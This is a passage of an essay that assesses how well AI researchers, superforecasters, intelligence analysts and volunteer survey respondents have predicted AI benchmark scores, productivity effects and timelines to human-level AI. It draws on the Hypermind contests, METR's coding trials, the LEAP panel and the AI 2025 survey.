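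Google published Minerva, a model that scored 50% on MATH, on the day the question closed. The previous best score was about 7%. If Google had published one day later, the official result would have stayed at about 7%, and the forecasters would have been judged too optimistic. The result is still evidence that they underestimated what models could do, since a model that could score 50% existed. But a single benchmark on a single date is a weak basis for judging anyone's foresight.

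Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions, which partly excuses them. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, and the group used software with no such limit. The June 2022 score was already at around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

He thought the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He based this on his own surprise, his impression that he was more bullish than most of his colleagues, and his memory of someone telling his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what current models could do. He had no dated forecasts from researchers, so the contest can't be used to confirm how badly they would have scored.

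The second year's results changed Steinhardt's view of experts. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly near the middle. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU for the second year running.

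The Hypermind miss illustrates what it means to read public facts better. Steinhardt had noticed in advance that combining two already published methods should give about 74% on MMLU, while the platform's median forecast was 72.5%. Anyone could have looked up these figures and methods, but seeing that the two methods would work together took knowledge of the literature. In the institute's tournament, superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%, because they had missed the news about Minerva. The AI experts had probably seen it in time. By the final round the superforecasters had learned of it and raised their forecasts, as one would expect if much of the experts' initial advantage came from following the field closely.

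Steinhardt ranked the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters, and both above the Hypermind forecasters. The tournament asked about 2024, not 2023, so he judged the experts and superforecasters against the latest Metaculus forecast instead of the actual result. The ranking was provisional, though the later results in the table match it.

Steinhardt suspected that experts looked better in 2023 than in 2022 partly because they put in more effort. His impression of expert opinion in 2022 came from hallway conversations, whereas the 2023 forecasts were numbers that people had thought about and knew would be scored, with some money at stake. He also acknowledged that experts who volunteer a forecast may be better than those who don't. Aschenbrenner's evidence about San Francisco also comes largely from informal conversations.

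In a comment beneath the 2023 results, a participant in both contests explained that they had withdrawn from the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Some readers thought a forecasting contest should welcome such knowledge. Another answered that employees and outside testers have promised to keep it confidential, and that using it would break the promise. Insiders have an enormous advantage on a question like this, but those who keep their promises will stay out, so public tournaments probably understate how well insiders could do on questions about the next model.

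### Forecasters against analysts with secrets

Intelligence agencies provide a test of how much secret information improves forecasts about world politics. In 2011 the US government began a four-year programme in which research teams competed to improve such forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin, and the term "superforecasters" originally referred to its best performers. During the same period, analysts with security clearances traded on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability.

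A newspaper column in November 2013 started a claim that soon spread, that superforecasters with no access to secrets had beaten the analysts by 30%. The column compared the top forecasters with the average for analysts who could read intercepted messages. Tetlock later described the comparison differently, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. He said the project had beaten the analysts' market by 25% or 30%, and that superforecasters were beating the project's own public market by about the same margin. If that is right, the two markets were about equally accurate, even though only the analysts could read classified reports.

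The main study behind the claim, by a team under the programme's manager, Seth Goldstein, covered 139 questions from late 2013 to mid-2014. The project's best method had an average error of 0.15 on a version of the Brier score, 34.7% lower than the 0.23 for the analysts' market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, concede that the study did not directly compare superforecasters with analysts, because the winning method drew on a mixed pool of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. They have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Their closest evidence is indirect. In the following year, a market made up of superforecasters did about as well as the winning method.

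Much of the gap may come from how the forecasts were combined. The project's method gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and certain test results, then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1 to correct for the caution that averaging introduces. The analysts' forecasts were combined only through a market, probably one with few trades. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022; the first name is a pseudonym), a review of the evidence, points out that the project did about as well as the analysts when it also used a market. A simple average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Goldstein's team had also picked the best method after seeing the results, though they replied that several others came within 2% of it.

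Readers of the review suggested further reasons for the gap. One was that intelligence analysts specialise, so an expert on the Horn of Africa who traded on the market might have been guessing the price of the rouble. Another was that the project gave its volunteers gift cards. One commenter, who had co-written a paper on forecasting in government, cited experiments in which people gave more weight to information because it was secret. Analysts may therefore have trusted classified reports too much when those reports were no better than the newspapers.

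Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested the value of intelligence reports. They compared 99 forecasts from 41 reports with those from the analysts' prediction market. Because such reports use phrases like "likely" or "a fair chance" instead of numbers, the researchers asked other analysts to read them and state the probabilities they implied. The readers also gave their own probabilities before and after reading. On average, reading a report did not make them more accurate.

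The study's weak point is that readers had to translate the reports' words into numbers. In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) argued against concluding that the market was more accurate than the reports. The readers' accuracy when they gave their own opinions correlated at 0.98 with their accuracy when they were supposed to give the report's. Five readers is a small sample, but the correlation suggests that they read their own views into vague sentences, and that the scores partly reflected the readers' accuracy rather than the reports'.

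None of these studies isolates the effect of access to secrets. To do that, researchers would have to give classified material to randomly chosen analysts and withhold it from others of the same ability. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that access to secrets did not give a group of professionals an obvious lead over well-organised outsiders, in a field where one might have expected it to.

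It is uncertain whether the analysts' experience applies to AI, because the secrets are of different kinds. An intercepted message may hint at what a government will do, but the government can still change its mind. Someone who has seen an unpublished benchmark score already knows the answer to a question about that score. An insider's private information about when AGI will arrive is more like the intercepted message, and the analysts' experience suggests that people can easily give such hints too much weight.

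### A forecast about coding speed

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI speeding up the work of AI researchers, so it matters whether people close to the technology can judge how much it speeds up work today. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with roughly equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers usually used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which were among the strongest available at the time.

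Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. This gap between feeling and measurement resembles the one in the studies of pilots, and it persisted here despite dozens of hours of direct experience.

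The researchers also described the design to outside experts and paid them according to how accurate their forecasts were. Thirty-four economists predicted, on average, that AI would cut the time by 39%. Fifty-four machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, predicted 38%. Knowing how the models work gave the machine-learning experts no visible advantage, and both groups were further from the result than the programmers themselves. The published averages combine company staff with academics, so readers can't tell from them which of the two did better.

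Tasks the programmers expected to take longer generally did, with correlations of around 0.6. They also had some idea where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks for which they predicted the largest savings. In scoring terms, they could discriminate between tasks but were badly calibrated about the size, and even the direction, of AI's overall effect.

All 88 experts answered the same question, so a single surprising result made them all wrong, and their errors should not be counted as 88 separate failures. The setting was also unusually hard for AI. The programmers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code it wrote. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold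 for smaller or unfamiliar projects, or for later models.

The later models did seem to help. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, in which 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February 2026 that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown of 9%. One reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives a speed-up of about 6% for the whole sample, and between 5% and 25% depending on the kind of task and programmer.

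METR considers all of these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users didn't take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not easily say how long each task had taken.

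The forecasters of 2025 may therefore have been right about how coding would change but wrong about when. They can't get credit for that in a trial with a fixed end date, just as someone who expected gold in 2026 couldn't get credit on the Olympiad question. However, the date is what matters for a claim that AGI will arrive by a particular year.

METR has since tried other methods, with widely differing results. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of work by seven METR technical staff and estimated that the tasks they did with Claude Code would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats this as a loose upper limit, since people give AI the tasks it is good at, and a task done ten times faster need not be worth ten times as much. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers,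 including software engineers, researchers and founders. It asked separately about speed and value, which can differ. For instance, a researcher might have AI build an interactive display of some data that would have taken days to build by hand, but that nobody would have bothered to build without AI.

According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed had replied. The 2025 trial had shown that such people's sense of their own speed was unreliable, though these respondents had much better tools. METR now hopes to return to controlled measurement with shorter and better-paid experiments, or with fixed tasks, which programmers can't withhold. As people depend more on AI, it becomes harder to find anyone willing to work without it, which is making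 the claims that most need checking more expensive to test.

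## Panels of invited experts

The 2022 tournament collected its specialists' forecasts before ChatGPT existed, and few of those specialists worked on AI. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members answer five or six questions about AI roughly every month, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. The institute repeats some questions to see who changes their mind, and includes some with near deadlines so it can start grading forecasts while the panel is still running.

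### Who sits on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the panel's first three rounds, or waves. They wanted people a government would be likely to consult, and listed candidates from four groups. They chose computer scientists mainly for their citations or highly rated conference papers, and economists mainly for their work on technology and growth. They drew company staff from the named contributors to leading AI models and the engineers of well-funded AI firms. The fourth group was researchers at think tanks that work on AI policy.

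By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 people from policy, 76 from industry, 76 computer scientists and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions for comparison. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000, with additional prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

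For most numerical questions, each expert gives a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The "median expert" forecast is the median of those medians. It doesn't show how much the experts disagree or how uncertain each one is, and each of these accounts for about half of the total variation in the forecasts.

Inviting people limits self-selection, since nobody can join just because they have strong views about AI. But people can decline, and company staff did so more often than others. Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the industry list (3.5%) took part, compared with between 8% and 11% on the other three lists. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the people the institute set out to represent but 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, at 14% of the first group and 28% of the second.

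Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, counting each employee of a top company about twice. Their main results hardly changed. However, weighting cannot show whether the employees who joined think like those who declined, and people working on secret projects may have had the most reason to decline. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so few of the panel's domain experts are insiders.

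### Forecasts and outcomes

Experts on the panel expected faster progress than the public on most questions, but where outcomes are now available, they usually still underestimated progress. Many of the outcomes below come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd is a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025 and later graded his own forecasts alongside everyone else's.

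| Question | Typical expert forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | about 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
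| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% chance by 2030 | Solution published in September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. When the panel made its forecasts in the summer of 2025, the best score was 19%. The median member of the public expected 50% by the end of 2030, while 23% of experts expected at least 90%. A score of at least 90% took a little over a year, so those experts came much closer than the median member of the public, though they had allowed more than five years.

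Extending the past trend in a straight line would have given a more accurate forecast than the median expert's. The best score had risen by roughly 1.5 points a month from about 1% in June 2024. At that pace it would reach 75% in the middle of 2028, two and a half years before the experts' date. Actual progress was far faster than even the straight line, which gives a score of only about 42% by September 2026. The experts had some reason to expect a slowdown, because no score can pass 100% and the last problems in a benchmark are often the hardest. Some panellists argued in their written explanations that the fastest gains were over. Others pointed out that models which reason at length before answering were new and likely to improve quickly, and on this benchmark they were right.

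Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the newer one. He also thinks he misread the early scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model whose very low score has just doubled may be close to a high score.

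The coding result looks worse for the experts than it is. In a wave that closed on 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, which was the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the top four models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

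Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15. He may have used another model or another set of problems. The experts' forecasts were too low on either figure, but each problem moves the score by almost seven points. The question also counts the best result by any model, so forecasters should have allowed for lucky runs raising the score without unlucky ones lowering it.

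The institute asked the time-horizon question more recently, in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked for the length of the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd says that AI reached three hours in April, perhaps because he uses the date of the model rather than the date of METR's measurement. In October he judged that his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

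The medians were also below the trend here. One panellist had written in 2025 that METR's results implied a time horizon growing by a factor of four to ten each year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. At those rates, a time horizon of 1.5 hours would grow by a factor of 2.6 to 5 in the 0.7 years from the start of the survey to the end of 2026, reaching between 4 and 7.5 hours. All three groups were in effect predicting that growth would slow immediately.

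The panellists underestimated how much AI would be used at work because they started from a figure that was too low, but they overestimated how fast its use would grow. The institute told them that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in 2024. Most expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. The researchers behind the 2% figure later revised their work, and the midpoint of their new range for 2024 was 4.1%. From that midpoint, AI use grew by about 40%, while the panellists had expected it to double.

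Revenue also grew faster than expected. Todd reports that superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that it had reached $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out too high. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

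Fast progress in AI caused nearly all the misses, so they amount to far fewer than five or six independent failures. The early results also favour people who expected fast progress, because a forecast for 2030 can already have proved too low but can't yet have proved too high. There is strong evidence that the panel underestimated what AI can do in mathematics and programming, but much less evidence on whether it also underestimated driverless cars, new drugs or economic growth.

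### Famous mathematical problems

The largest error was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In LEAP's second wave, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2030, and 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years, according to Todd, so it may be years before these forecasts can be officially graded. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

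A forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.64 when the event happens. A quarter of the experts had said 50% or more, which scores 0.25 or better. Optimistic panellists most often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes. Most of the pessimists did not mention the remark, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

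The solution came 20 months after the remark, from a different company. The remark was therefore slightly early and wrong about who would succeed, but panellists who took it seriously made better forecasts than those who relied on the mathematician best placed to judge the problems. The remark was public, so anyone could have used it, but it was hard to know which company statements to believe. Panellists who distrusted such statements had reasons, including Elon Musk's long run of missed promises about self-driving cars.

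AI researchers outside the panel had been even further off. AI Impacts, a research group, regularly surveys people who have published at the leading AI conferences, and more than 1,000 of them answered in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054, which was 28 years after the first solution arrived.

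A median of 2054 still allows for a solution by September 2026, with a probability of about 4% if the chance were the same in every year. Most people who expect AI to improve steadily would put the probability for the first two years even lower. LEAP's experts, asked some months later, were already much more optimistic, and their two answers imply even odds by about 2037. Part of the difference comes from the wording, as LEAP also counted substantial help from AI.

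The dates from these surveys also depend on how the answers are analysed. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within ten years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then fit a smooth curve through each person's answers and combine the curves into one, and that both steps require judgement. A different choice of curve could move a date like 2054 by some years, but is unlikely to move it by 28.

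The surveys had already given reasons for caution. In the first, in 2016, the median researcher expected AI to write a high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022, four years earlier than expected. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within about six years, which did not happen. According to Murphy and colleagues, the people who answered in 2016 had less experience and fewer citations than those who did not, and both traits were associated with expecting human-level AI sooner.

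Later surveys show how quickly researchers' forecasts can change. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The 2022 survey had put the date 13 years later. The 2023 researchers also gave a much later date for the automation of every occupation, although an occupation consists of tasks. Such different answers to nearly the same question mean that neither date can be a settled belief.

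### When superforecasters expect faster progress

Superforecasters generally expected less AI progress than experts did, both in the 2022 tournament and in LEAP's first three waves. In the LEAP waves, the two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable 69% of the time, and when they differed, superforecasters were more cautious in 86% of cases. A reader might have concluded that AI experts foresee progress in their field better than good general forecasters do.

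By the spring of 2026, the order had changed on two prominent questions. The median superforecaster expected a model to first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, the median expert in 2030, and the public in 2037. If the time horizon keeps growing four- to tenfold a year, a model will reach that level between January and July 2027, earlier than all three groups forecast.

The other question concerned AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human. Assuming such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

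Those dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives this century, and both groups gave that only an 80% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the result as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but the median expert's overall chance of AGI by then is 50% of 80%, or 40%. The same expert gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 on the same assumption, which is 60% overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% roughly halfway between the two dates, at about 2057. The three-year gap between the groups is also small compared with the range from 2039 to 2065, in which the median expert placed the middle half of the probability.

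A repeated question gives better evidence that superforecasters changed their views. In the first and eighth waves, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters still expected slightly less impact than experts, but the gap had narrowed by about half in nine months.

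One explanation is that superforecasters respond more to new evidence, as they did in 2022 when they caught up with the news about Minerva. If that is the usual pattern, specialists are ahead only until the news spreads. Another explanation is that the superforecasters had further to move because their forecasts started lower. Either way, an outsider can't assume that experts will always predict faster progress than superforecasters, or correct a superforecaster's date by making it earlier.

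Superforecasters have a stake in one of LEAP's questions. In the fifth wave, the institute asked when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post left out nuances from the full report. By July 2026, an analysis by the institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

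### Asking what the panel will say

AGI has no agreed test, so the institute asked panellists for the probability that more than half of them would one day agree that it exists. Several other LEAP questions depend on the panel's later opinion, and one of them led to a public correction.

That question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each description as the closest match. In the rapid case, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. On average, the experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The first version of the white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress, and compared this figure with the much bolder claims of company leaders.

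Readers on an online forum pointed out that the experts had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Under the squared penalty that the institute used, the member in the earlier example, who sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, should answer 29%. If the penalty were the distance from the result, a member with the same belief should answer 15%.

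Probably few panellists did this calculation. The question ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering with a probability. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped another question, on AI in schools, because so many people had misunderstood it. The public expected slower progress than experts on most questions, but gave the rapid scenario 26%, more than the experts' 23%. The public may have thought rapid progress more likely, but confusion about the question could have produced the same result.

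The institute accepted the point. By early December 2025 it had changed the white paper and its announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the institute something to score. They also argued that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict how the others will vote. They noted, fairly, that their main findings rested on many other questions.

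Another criticism was that the scenarios left no option for someone who expected less progress than the slowest one described. That scenario had AI handling about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours, and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. The researchers replied that such a person could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both replies are reasonable, but together they mean that someone who chose "slow" could expect AI to stall or to progress a good deal more. The figures of 23% and 28% are therefore a poor measure of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

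The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids part of the problem because panellists estimate the probability of a majority rather than the size of a vote. Their answers still combine beliefs about when AGI will arrive and when their colleagues will agree that it has. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for a decade should answer 2045.

### Company staff and economists

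As groups, AI company staff, economists, computer scientists and policy researchers expected much the same future in LEAP's first three waves, although individuals within each group disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues looked for the differences people often assume, such as company employees expecting fast progress and economists being sceptical. They compared each pair of the four groups on 68 forecasts and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 20.

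This counts against the idea that working in the industry gives people a distinctive view of AI, but it is weak evidence about insiders at the five leading companies. A comparison between groups of around 70 people can miss moderate differences, and only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for those companies. If those 20 saw something the others missed, their answers would hardly have shifted the group's median. Testing for this would require recruiting many more insiders and reporting their results separately.

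A second study by the institute has the same limitation but separates two questions that LEAP tends to combine: how far AI will advance, and how it would affect economic growth, productivity, employment and inequality if it advanced quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed 401 members of the public, 69 prominent economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 forecasters with strong records between October 2025 and February 2026.

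The separation matters because different people have the relevant knowledge. Two people may both expect ordinary economic growth, one because they doubt that AI will improve much and the other because they think even very capable AI would take decades to change how firms work. An AI company employee might know better than the first person. But nothing the employee learns from a training run would settle how quickly firms would change, and an economist who has studied how earlier technologies spread may know more about that. The study puts company staff and policy researchers in one group, so its group results cannot show what company staff alone believe.

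Conditional forecasts are also harder to grade. If AI does not advance rapidly, nobody will find out whether the economists or the industry group were right about the effects of rapid progress. The forecasts about later economic growth and employment cannot be graded yet in any case. Neither can the LEAP experts' median forecast that the number of white-collar jobs in the US will grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The long-range forecasts about harm are also unresolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050.

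Some of the unresolved questions should distinguish experts from superforecasters better than the benchmarks have. In 2025 the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. The share at the end of 2024 was 0.27%, and doubling every year would bring it to about 17%, so the experts expected growth to continue at roughly that pace and the superforecasters expected it to slow. On medicines, the superforecasters gave the higher forecast. They expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

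## Forecasts by volunteers

The Forecasting Research Institute chose whom to invite to its panel, but most online surveys about AI are open to anyone, so they attract people who already follow the subject closely. These volunteers are not representative of experts in general. Aschenbrenner says the few hundred people with situational awareness all expect AGI this decade. Many volunteers expect something similar, and a survey can still show whether they forecast better than volunteers who don't.

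AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey of this kind with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people responded. The organisers promoted it on Twitter (now X), through a mailing list and among people they knew (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years of it or less.

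Half of the respondents saw at least a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Nine in ten saw at least a 50% chance of this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI considers this mix of views fairly common among people who work on AI safety.

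The table shows the median forecasts for the end of 2025. Two of the starting values changed during the survey, when OpenAI announced its o3 model.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
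| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1. A model can score above 1 by beating the reference solution.

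### How good the benchmark forecasts were

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because errors in opposite directions offset each other. OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks into the survey. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was around 30 points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10 points too high.

Even the analyst who wrote up the results at Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, overreacted to o3. In May 2025, the analyst predicted that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. The analyst later blamed this prediction partly on giving too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

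The volunteers still did much better on FrontierMath than the invited panel, whose median expert did not expect 75% until the end of 2030. Todd, forecasting for that panel in August 2025, expected 32% by the end of 2026, less than the volunteers had expected a year earlier. But the volunteers had started from a higher figure, the 24% that o3 scored in OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI's highest result for the model was about 19%.

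A misleading starting value also explains part of the error on Cybench. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which added to 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of drawing attention to what their models could do in a cyberattack.

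The volunteers' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. They reasoned that companies compete hard on this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Those arguments are sensible, and Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 81%. The many models it had tested had solved 87% of the problems between them, though no single model had solved that many.

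Two of the outcomes are less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and some strong models had not been tested. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score comes from a different test from the one respondents had in mind.

### Early and late dates for human-level AI

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059 on the survey's scoring scale, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The second group scored slightly higher, but Epoch AI calculated a p-value of 0.39, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time if the groups were equally accurate.

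A p-value of 0.39 implies a standard error of about 0.085, so the 95% confidence interval for the later group's lead runs from about −0.09 to 0.24. That would rule out a large advantage for either group if the respondents' errors were independent. But all respondents forecast the same five outcomes, and benchmark results tend to rise and fall together, so the near-tie is good evidence about 2025 but much weaker evidence about which group would do better over many years.

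The two groups did disagree about the benchmarks. People with earlier dates tended to forecast higher scores, and some of those forecasts were too high while others were closer than the median. But people can disagree about dates without disagreeing about scores. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, expected it around 2031. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. If two people forecast the same scores and disagree only about what the scores mean, the results cannot show which of them is right.

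The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that the world is "naively" on track for human-level AI in 2030, because that was the volunteers' median date and they were about right on benchmarks. The "naively" is needed because the people who expected human-level AI after 2030 were about equally right on benchmarks, so by the same reasoning the world would also be on track for their later dates. In the 2022 tournament, too, there was almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk.

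Some forecasters with early dates for human-level AI scored well. Three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly. Three people picked at random would be very unlikely to all finish in the top tenth, as these three did. But colleagues who discuss AI every day don't forecast independently, and Lifland, who worked with them, chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. He kept his own entry anonymous for that reason. An outsider who wanted to follow the best volunteers would have learned more from these scores than from anyone's date for human-level AI.

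### Revenue, biological risk and public opinion

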